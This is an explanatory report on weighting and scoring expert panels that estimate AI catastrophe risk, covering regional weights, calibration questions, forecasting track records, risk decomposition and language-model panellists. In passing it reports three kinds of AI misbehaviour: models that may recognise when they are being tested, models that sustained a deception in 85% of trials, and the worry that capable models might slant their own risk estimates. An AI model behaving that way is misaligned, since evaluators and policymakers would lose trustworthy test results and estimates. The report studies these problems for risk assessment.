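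## What does weighting by region or demography do to AI estimates?

When too many pensioners and too few students answer a poll, pollsters often give each student's answer more weight, which reduces the pensioners' influence. Analysts can weight a panel of AI experts by region or demography in the same way. Someone has to decide which population the panel should resemble, and the weights change the estimate only if the groups disagree.

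### How survey weights work

A survey weight is a group's target share divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 100 experts answer a question, 80 from region A and 20 from region B, and the organisers want each region to count for half. Each expert from region A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each from region B gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so one expert from region B counts as much as four from region A.

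The average becomes less precise, because half of it now depends on 20 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give an equally precise average:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If a survey has 80 experts from one group and 20 from another, weighting the groups equally gives each expert in the first a weight of 0.625 and each in the second a weight of 2.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5² = 156.25, so the effective sample size is 100² / 156.25 = 64. The margin of error is therefore 25% larger than it would be with 100 equally weighted experts. The effective sample is smaller than 64 if the experts share errors, because the formula treats their answers as independent.

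Weighting by region moves the average towards the population that the organisers chose. The average moves by the change in a region's share of the weight multiplied by the gap between the regions. If the gap is 20 points, raising region B's share from 20% to 50% moves the average by 6 points. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, so it may not be worthwhile when the gap is small. If answers within each region have a standard deviation of 20 points, weighting improves the estimate of an average that counts both regions equally only when the regions' true averages differ by more than 5 points.

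Real panels are unrepresentative in several ways at once. Pollsters usually deal with this by raking, which means adjusting the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeating until all the targets roughly match. Raking doesn't require a target for every combination of characteristics, such as female economists in Asia, which is useful because a small panel has too few members to fill them all. But no weighting method can represent a group with no members on the panel, and weighting relies on the assumption that the members who answered think like those who didn't.

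### Which population should the panel match?

A pollster usually knows whom the poll should describe, such as a country's voters. An international panel on AI could try to match the world's AI researchers, its states or its people. The choice matters a great deal for a panel like that of Saeri and colleagues. Of their 272 experts, 211 gave a region, and all but one of those fit into six groups:

| Region | Experts | Share of panel | Share if every UN member state counts equally | Share of world population |
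|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43% | 1% | 5% |
| Europe | 76 | 36% | 22% | 9% |
| Asia and the Middle East | 23 | 11% | 24% | 59% |
| Oceania | 15 | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Africa | 2 | 1% | 28% | 19% |

If every state counted equally, the panel's two African experts would together have 28% of the weight, and the effective sample would fall from 210 to about 19. If states were weighted by population, the effective sample would be about 29, and one African expert would count as much as roughly 180 North Americans. Either weighted estimate would depend largely on two people who were not chosen to represent Africa.

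Matching states makes sense for a body that answers to governments. The United Nations recruited its own panel this way, considering nominations from member states. Matching the world's population treats every person as equal, although a handful of experts can't show what billions of people think. Matching AI researchers describes opinion in the field but gives most of the weight to places that already have laboratories. Each target describes a different group, so none is the accurate one.

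An organisation that weights researchers by region has to decide whether a researcher's region is where they live or where they come from. In the sample of AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 18% lived in Asia but 49% came from there, while 45% lived in North America and 15% came from there. If the organisers wanted Asia to have half the weight, each Asian respondent would count 2.8 times if region meant where they live, and about once if it meant where they come from.

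### Asian and North American researchers

The best-known evidence that region matters comes from a survey that is now ten years old, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018). The survey went to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years of 2016. The figure was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

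The 44-year gap is real, but it was far smaller on some other questions in the same survey:

| Years from 2016 until even odds of automation | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 30 | 74 |
| Every occupation | 104 | 169 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 |

The two groups almost agreed about when truck driving would be automated. The work is concrete, and both groups expected it to be automated fairly soon. Their estimates differed by the most years on broad questions that left respondents to imagine many of the details.

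With a gap this large, the weights can determine the headline estimate. If we assume for simplicity that researchers in each region think the chance of arrival is the same every year, a linear pool with 80% of the weight on North America reaches a 50% chance of arrival after about 61 years. Equal weights give 46 years, and 80% on Asia gives 35.

Other characteristics mattered less than region. Grace and colleagues ran a regression that included region, gender, seniority, citations and question format. North Americans' estimates were about 2.9 times those of Asians, while gender, seniority and citations had no clear effect. However, only about 5% of respondents were women, so the survey could have missed a sizeable gender difference.

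By 2023 the regional gap was smaller. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the source of the 2047 date mentioned earlier, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked the same question of a much larger group, drawn from 2,778 researchers at six publication venues. Researchers with Asian undergraduate degrees expected the milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The gap shrank partly because "everyone else" includes Europeans, whose forecasts fell between those of the other two groups in 2016. Expectations everywhere had also moved closer to the present, which leaves less room for gaps of decades.

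The researchers who reply also differ from those who don't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that respondents to a 2019 survey were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. Industry researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but may also have more reason to exaggerate their abilities or play down their dangers. A survey that reaches too few of them could therefore produce estimates that are too high or too low.

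### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues published their Delphi study in June 2026. Most of the core team work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the experts came from 37 countries. The organisers invited 826 people, either from a database of conference attendees and authors or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 took part. The other hundred or so participants apparently came through professional networks or the open self-nomination form, and nobody can calculate a response rate for them.

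Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The three Delphi rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, so their headline figures are linear pools.

Under "business as usual", with no additional safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Dangerous capabilities came first at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, extreme concentration of power at 18.0% and competition between developers at 16.6%. When they instead assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for competition fell to 7%, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

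Saeri and colleagues warn that these percentages summarise what a panel believes and aren't calibrated frequencies. But according to one heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, the 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. That wording makes the probability sound like a property of the risks, although the sentence underneath attributes it to the experts.

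The published results include no breakdown by region, gender or employer. The data are public, so others could attempt one, but some groups would have too few experts. Only 9 of the experts who named their type of employer worked at frontier AI companies. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions, had only 34 qualified raters. If they had the same regional mix as the panel, about 27 came from North America or Europe and probably none from Africa, where the effects of a hotter climate will be severe.

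The study allows a rough comparison between specialists and the wider panel. Everyone could name up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their field. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 27%, in line with the specialists' ratings. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's concerns and twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Specialists may judge severity more accurately, or the two questions may have measured different things. Saeri and colleagues also suspect a bias in the opposite direction, since people who choose to work on a risk may be unusually worried about it.

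### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about AI roughly every month. Its first three waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Murphy and colleagues weighted the experts to match only the people they had first invited, raking on age, gender, continent, education, experience, employment at a top AI lab and ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI catastrophe. They also gave the four professions equal weight.

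| Characteristic | Invited | Responded | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |

People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as among invitees, but Murphy and colleagues found that weighting didn't substantially change any of the results. This is reassuring about the headline figures, though it doesn't show that the groups agree. Weighting cut the effective altruists' share by 16 percentage points, so their answers would have to differ from other people's by more than 6 points to move an average by one point. North Americans' share fell by 5 percentage points, so the gap would have to be 20 points. The weighting target was 60% North American, so the weighted results can't show what an evenly balanced world panel would have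 said.

The four professions' forecasts also differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This is some reassurance for a body worried about having too many economists or too few computer scientists.

Larger differences appear between the experts and the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on one in May and June, the three groups answered as follows:

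| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 58% | 70% | 42% |

The public is the least hopeful about AI but also gives the lowest chance of a major harm event. An organisation that gave ordinary people more weight, perhaps because they will bear the consequences, would therefore report a lower probability of disaster, which could be the opposite of what it expected. People may dislike what AI is doing to their work and relationships without expecting it to kill anyone, and a single probability of disaster does not reflect that dislike.

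The timelines need care too, because they are conditional. Forecasting Research Institute staff asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, which combined with the experts' median year gives a 40% chance by 2050. The chance reaches 50% only around 2057, if the probability is spread evenly between the experts' median and their 75th percentile, 2065.

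The forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, meaning an event in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress is rapid. The 2050 estimate is therefore five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Saeri and colleagues report higher figures, but they use a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

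Differences between groups can also change quickly. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade and 8 for a technology of the century. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months. If an organisation sets weights once and keeps them for years, they may correct for a disagreement that no longer exists.

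*ForecastBench* (2024) quotes a description of an earlier group of superforecasters, of whom 83% were men and 74% were US citizens. If LEAP's 60 superforecasters resemble that group, only about 16 aren't American. Murphy and colleagues left them unweighted, which is reasonable when the aim is to use their forecasting records, but an organisation that wanted proven forecasters from every region would struggle to find enough to weight.

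### Local knowledge or something else?

The case for regional weights is strongest if experts in different places disagree because they know different things. That is plausible for questions with local answers, but the date when machines can do every task is the same everywhere. Researchers in Beijing and Boston may each know things about their own country's laboratories that the other doesn't, but then they should share what they know, because a fixed regional weight would preserve the difference in information.

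The 2016 results fit this explanation badly. Grace and colleagues defined region by undergraduate university, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working elsewhere by then. They published at the same conferences as their American colleagues and could read the same papers. If local information caused the gap, its effect lasted after they moved to another continent. Attitudes to technology formed early in life seem at least as likely a cause. This is a guess, because Grace and colleagues didn't compare the Asian researchers who had left with those who had stayed.

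Question wording also has large effects on estimates. In 2023, researchers who named a year for a given probability expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave a probability for a given year implied 34 years. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the expected date about 70 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so neither effect can explain why Asian and North American researchers differed. But if small changes in phrasing matter this much, two groups could easily read the same English sentence differently.

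The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar difficulty with a question that asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a forecast of other people's opinions is different from the probability of rapid progress, and the institute revised both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to the comments on the post. Experts from countries where people talk about AI in different ways could answer such a question differently even if they expected the same future.

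Selection bias is harder to rule out. In 2016, researchers from Asian universities were 31% of respondents and 34% of a sample of those who hadn't replied, so uneven response rates between regions can't have produced the gap. Within each region, though, enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Authors at two conferences also don't represent their regions. A researcher from Lagos who gets a paper into a top machine learning conference is highly selected, and may have more in common with the other authors there than with officials at home.

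On questions with one worldwide answer, regional weights look more like a way of representing people than of correcting errors. That can be a good reason to use them, provided the organisation says so. With little extra work, it could also test this in its next elicitation by recording experts' origin and residence, giving half the experts from each region a more tightly worded question, and letting everyone see the others' reasons before answering again. A regional gap caused by differences in knowledge should shrink once experts have shared what they know, while one caused by wording should already be smaller among those given the tighter question. Saeri and colleagues ran the repeated rounds needed for part of this test, but their 17 experts from Asia and two from Africa were too few to carry it out.

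## Can experts be tested on questions that predict their judgment of AI risk?

Analysts only need to know where a panel's members come from to weight it by region, but weighting it by performance requires calibration questions close enough to the target questions that good scores on one set predict good judgment on the other. Good scores did not ensure good judgment in the WHO's *Toxoplasma* panels, which passed the calibration test but gave estimates that contradicted the parasite's life cycle. Many questions about AI have checkable answers, but few of them are closely related to catastrophe.

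### Candidate questions

An expert who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to judge how fast capabilities will improve, who will use them, whether safeguards will hold and how much damage would follow. Each kind of checkable question tests only part of this:

| Calibration question | What it tests | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Sense of how fast AI is improving | Weeks or months |
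| Release dates and restrictions | Understanding of companies and governments | Months |
| Investment, revenue and data centres | Sense of how fast the industry is growing | About a year |
| Incidents and financial losses | Sense of how much harm a capability leads to | About a year |
| Results of safety tests | Understanding of how AI systems behave | One generation of models |

Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect, but they show whether a capability exists, not how likely or harmful its use would be. Participants in the workshop that led to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also worried that developers game the tests and that AI systems may recognise when someone is testing them.

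New benchmark results published during a survey can give late respondents an advantage. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR, which runs the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have used that result in their forecast, so it would be unfair to score them against people who answered in April.

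AI companies decide when to release their models, so their employees may already know the release dates. They may also know how unreleased models score on benchmarks. If a panel included both company staff and outsiders, performance weighting could give the staff most of the influence because of their access to this information rather than their judgment.

Questions about government restrictions avoid that problem but depend heavily on wording. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, so an expert who had foreseen this kind of intervention would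 get no credit for it.

Figures on investment change more steadily. The institute's median expert expects the world's largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and analysts can check progress every year. A good forecast would show that someone understands the industry's growth, but would be little evidence that they understand its dangers.

Questions about losses from cybercrime are closer to AI risk itself. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Analysts will be able to score only the forecast whose condition comes true. The total also includes crimes committed without AI. According to the workshop participants, databases of software vulnerabilities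 usually don't record whether AI played a part, and as criminals adopt AI everywhere, researchers will lose the AI-free baseline they need to measure its effect.

Questions about safety test results look like the best candidates, because these tests concern how AI systems behave when they could do harm. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites one study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Analysts could ask experts to predict such rates for a new model before anyone tests it. But Lohn points out that these results don't show how people would respond, such as whether a government would follow the AI's advice.

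### Forecasters' record on AI

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of these had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

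| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would put the chance of all four at 0.2% for the experts and about 0.003% for the superforecasters, which would be evidence of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But the same advances in language models were behind all four results, and if they count as a single surprise, the evidence is only about three to one.

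Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So a forecaster who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done well on AI and badly on energy.

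Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no catastrophe does well on such a test until a catastrophe happens.

The organisers wanted to know whether short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. They found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. If the most and least accurate forecasters make similar estimates, giving more weight to the accurate ones will barely move the panel's median. The classical model could still move it a long way by putting nearly all the weight on one or two people, but the direction would depend on who happened to score highest. The test was weak,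 because 38 questions on many subjects measure each person's skill at forecasting AI only roughly, and a noisy score can hide a real relationship.

Some forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can now be checked too. The results below come from the institute's reports, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, who is one of the panel's forecasters:

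| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

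The programming score rested on 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The experts had in effect forecast two correct solutions and the model found five, so what looks like their worst miss was a difference of three problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of the 15.

Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the panel's median forecast of a 60% chance of such a result by 2040 was reasonable, but hardly anyone expected it so soon. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

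Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If analysts weighted forecasters by their accuracy on questions like these, company leaders would get the most weight, and they also have the largest financial stake in what governments believe about AI. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasting AI's capabilities and its effects on the world seem to be different skills, and estimating the risk of catastrophe requires both.

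Forecasters have found AI difficult to predict for years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored machine learning researchers' forecasts of AI milestones from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. The Brier score was 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites an analysis of 152 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecasts beat chance but were worse than the site's average for all subjects.

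Experts' records of forecasting AI progress could still improve one part of a risk estimate, the probability of rapid progress. The panel's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities and a panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall estimate would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If analysts gave more weight to the experts who foresaw recent progress, and the chance of rapid progress rose to 50%, the estimate would be 3%. Scores on benchmark questions could justify that change, but they don't test whether the 1% and the 5% are accurate.

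### Why nobody can score a catastrophe probability

Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, and a calm one puts it at 1%. If none occurs, the calm expert will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the worried one 90%, so the evidence would favour the calm expert by only 1.1 to one. It would take 32 such decades to favour the calm expert by 20 to one. A catastrophe would favour the worried expert by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

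Past cases don't help much either, because people disagree about which ones resemble an AI catastrophe. Lohn describes a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. Much of their disagreement was therefore over which history to use as a base rate.

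Smaller disasters may provide some evidence sooner. The median expert's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute imply roughly a 15% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Analysts will be able to check whether it happens, but it is again a single event, and someone who correctly forecasts a fatal power grid failure may know nothing about how AI could threaten a tenth of humanity.

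### Scoring forecasts of other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with another group's judgment. The organisers split forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, ask each person to predict the other group's median estimate, and score the prediction by how close it is. If forecasters believe that the other group is well informed and trying to get the right answer, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth. They therefore have a reason to work hard on questions that may never have a known answer, and they get their scores within weeks.

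Reciprocal scoring can penalize accurate forecasters when both groups are wrong. Suppose someone in 2022 had given AI a 50% chance of winning olympiad gold by mid-2025. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so reciprocal scoring would have ranked this person among the worst forecasters in the tournament. AI did win gold by then, so scoring by the outcome would have ranked them among the best.

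Reciprocal scoring, which rewards experts for predicting other experts' answers, is a particular problem for an international panel. A fraud specialist in Nairobi who knows something that most of the panel has missed would score better by guessing the majority's view than by answering honestly. Weights based on such scores would favour the people most familiar with mainstream opinion, and the panel would lose the knowledge it recruited local specialists for. Reciprocal scoring is safer as an incentive to think carefully than as a source of weights.

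### Breaking the risk into steps

Another approach is to divide a risk into parts small enough to compare with data. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have taken this furthest for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model combines four factors:

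- the number of attackers
- how many attacks each one attempts per year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

They first estimated these factors without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, a ransomware attack, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their differences with a facilitator and estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the full set of models, and one human expert looked through them for implausible values.

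The AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine models. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

This approach lets analysts catch a wrong model. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses don't rise, analysts know they have to review the model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage would be much harder to prove wrong.

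But errors multiply along with the factors. If all four estimates are twice too high, the total is 16 times too high. The steps of an attack also depend on one another. If three steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if an AI system that can do one can do them all. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. The workshop participants also thought that many models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a few chosen scenarios. For loss of control, which has no past cases to supply a baseline, even the choice of steps is guesswork.

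When there are no data for a step, analysts can rely only on the experts' agreement, which is weak evidence. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI of different abilities would help someone write malware. The panels' answers to the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Members of one panel may agree because they have discussed the question, and a second panel could reach a quite different answer.

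### Language models as panellists

According to Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, which is a long time for questions about AI. They replaced the experts with language models, using five copies of a model that each play a different specialist, such as a threat analyst or a malware engineer. The copies estimate separately, read an anonymous summary of the arguments and estimate again. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study.

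Nobody knows the true values of the risks, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on benchmark results they could check. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' results, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels also gave plausible ranges, but these contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

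These tests are easier than the real task. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the panels' estimates for two of the three benchmarks were no better than noise. Much of their success therefore came from knowing which systems are generally stronger. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the hidden system was better than all the others and the panel had to extrapolate, as experts always must when they estimate the risk from future AI.

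Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. Their simulated panels came close to SaferAI's ransomware experts on probabilities but diverged on the numbers of attackers and attacks. Most of the simulated experts also started from too low a figure for the damage from each attack. Their written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the average ransom by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was about victims who do pay. A clearer question removed most of the gap. To make the same correction with human experts, the organisers would have had to call everyone back.

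Language models given the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation by Bamber and colleagues produced a median of about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120. Adding observations published since 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's medians by a further 11% to 28%. The gap could mean that the models have outdated information or that the experts were too pessimistic, and only the future sea level can settle which.

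Five simulated experts are also much less diverse than they look. After reading the summary, different characters played by the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.4 points. An international body using simulated panels would therefore get more diversity from varying the models than from adding characters.

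AI forecasters have a strong general record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters that summer, but by a margin so small that it could easily be luck. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI progress as an exception, which the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) than on ordinary ones. Most risk models consist of conditional questions about AI, so both weaknesses affect forecasts of them.

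The 22 experts at the workshop were interested in simulated panels but doubtful about using them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) warns of circularity, because the systems estimating the risk are the same kind as those posing it. More capable models might even slant their estimates. The paper also cites research in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented contexts, which could mean worse answers for the regions that international panels already struggle to represent. Governments may also reject a machine's estimate even if it is accurate. The paper suggests combining simulated panels with human oversight, which seems right for now. A body could use the models to find ambiguous questions and update old estimates, and leave the final judgment to people.

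### Describing uncertainty without a probability

Lohn thinks that asking for a probability of catastrophe is often the wrong question. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the chance of rolling one is at least 1/6, which he calls Belief. At most four sides can have one, so the chance is at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know, and a single probability leaves that out.

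Lohn would have experts divide 100% between certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A probability of 25% could come from an expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or from one who puts 0.1% on catastrophe, 0.3% on safety and 99.6% on ignorance. A policymaker should treat these two estimates very differently. Lohn recommends that governments keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

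The extra questions take little effort, and the answers would help explain why experts disagree. Combining the answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest represents certainty of safety, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. These rules treat the experts' evidence as independent. A simple average, which suits experts who have read the same reports, gives 17.5%. Lohn admits that the variety of results is an important shortcoming, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

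Lohn's formula turns his second expert's 0.1% and 0.3% into a probability of 25% by ignoring everything the expert doesn't know. This is a problem because someone who is 99.6% ignorant has no good reason to say 25%, just as nobody can say 1/3 for the die without assuming something about its hidden sides.

Lohn also co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which argues for quantitative risk models. Probabilities are better for questions that analysts can check, such as next year's crime losses or a new model's behaviour in a safety test, because they can be scored. Forecasts of the catastrophe itself can't be scored, so using Belief and Plausibility there loses little and shows how much is unknown. But the range they give may not settle a decision. A range of 3% to 32% is enough to justify a safeguard that is worth buying whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, but if the threshold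 is 5%, the official still has to decide which end of the range to believe.

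## How can calibration and representation be joined in one procedure?

An organization that has scored its experts on calibration questions and also wants every region to count can consider both calibration and region when it recruits experts, weights their judgments or publishes results. A hypothetical panel shows how much the choice matters.

Eight experts estimate the chance that AI causes a certain harm by 2035. The five from region A say 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 20%, an average of 12%. The three from region B say 30%, 40% and 50%, an average of 40%. Region B has 80% of the two regions' combined population. After a test, performance weighting gives a weight of 0.6 to one of the experts who said 10%, 0.3 to the one who said 15% and 0.1 to the one who said 30%. The other five get zero weight.

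### One panel, six estimates

| Rule | Estimate | Region B's share of the weight | Largest weight on one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 22.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Equal regions | 26% | 50% | 17% |
| Regions weighted by population | 34.4% | 80% | 27% |
| Performance weights | 13.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Performance weights within regions, regions equal | 20.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Even mix of performance and equal weights | 18% | 24% | 36% |

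The median is 17.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 18.8%. Neither uses the regions or the scores.

The 22.5% is the average opinion of the people who took part. If the organisers had found two more experts in region B who said 40%, the average would have been 26%. Weighting the regions equally also gives 26%, but it uses three people to represent all of region B. With population weights, the same three people represent four-fifths of the population, and the resulting 34.4% is a guess at what experts would say on average if they were spread across the regions in proportion to population.

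The 13.5% from performance weighting is the best estimate of the truth if good scores on the calibration questions predict good judgment about this harm. It is close to region A's average because region A's experts have 90% of the weight. To get the 20.8%, analysts compare experts only with others from their own region and then give each region half the weight. The 18% suits someone who thinks the calibration questions are informative but doesn't want to rely on them.

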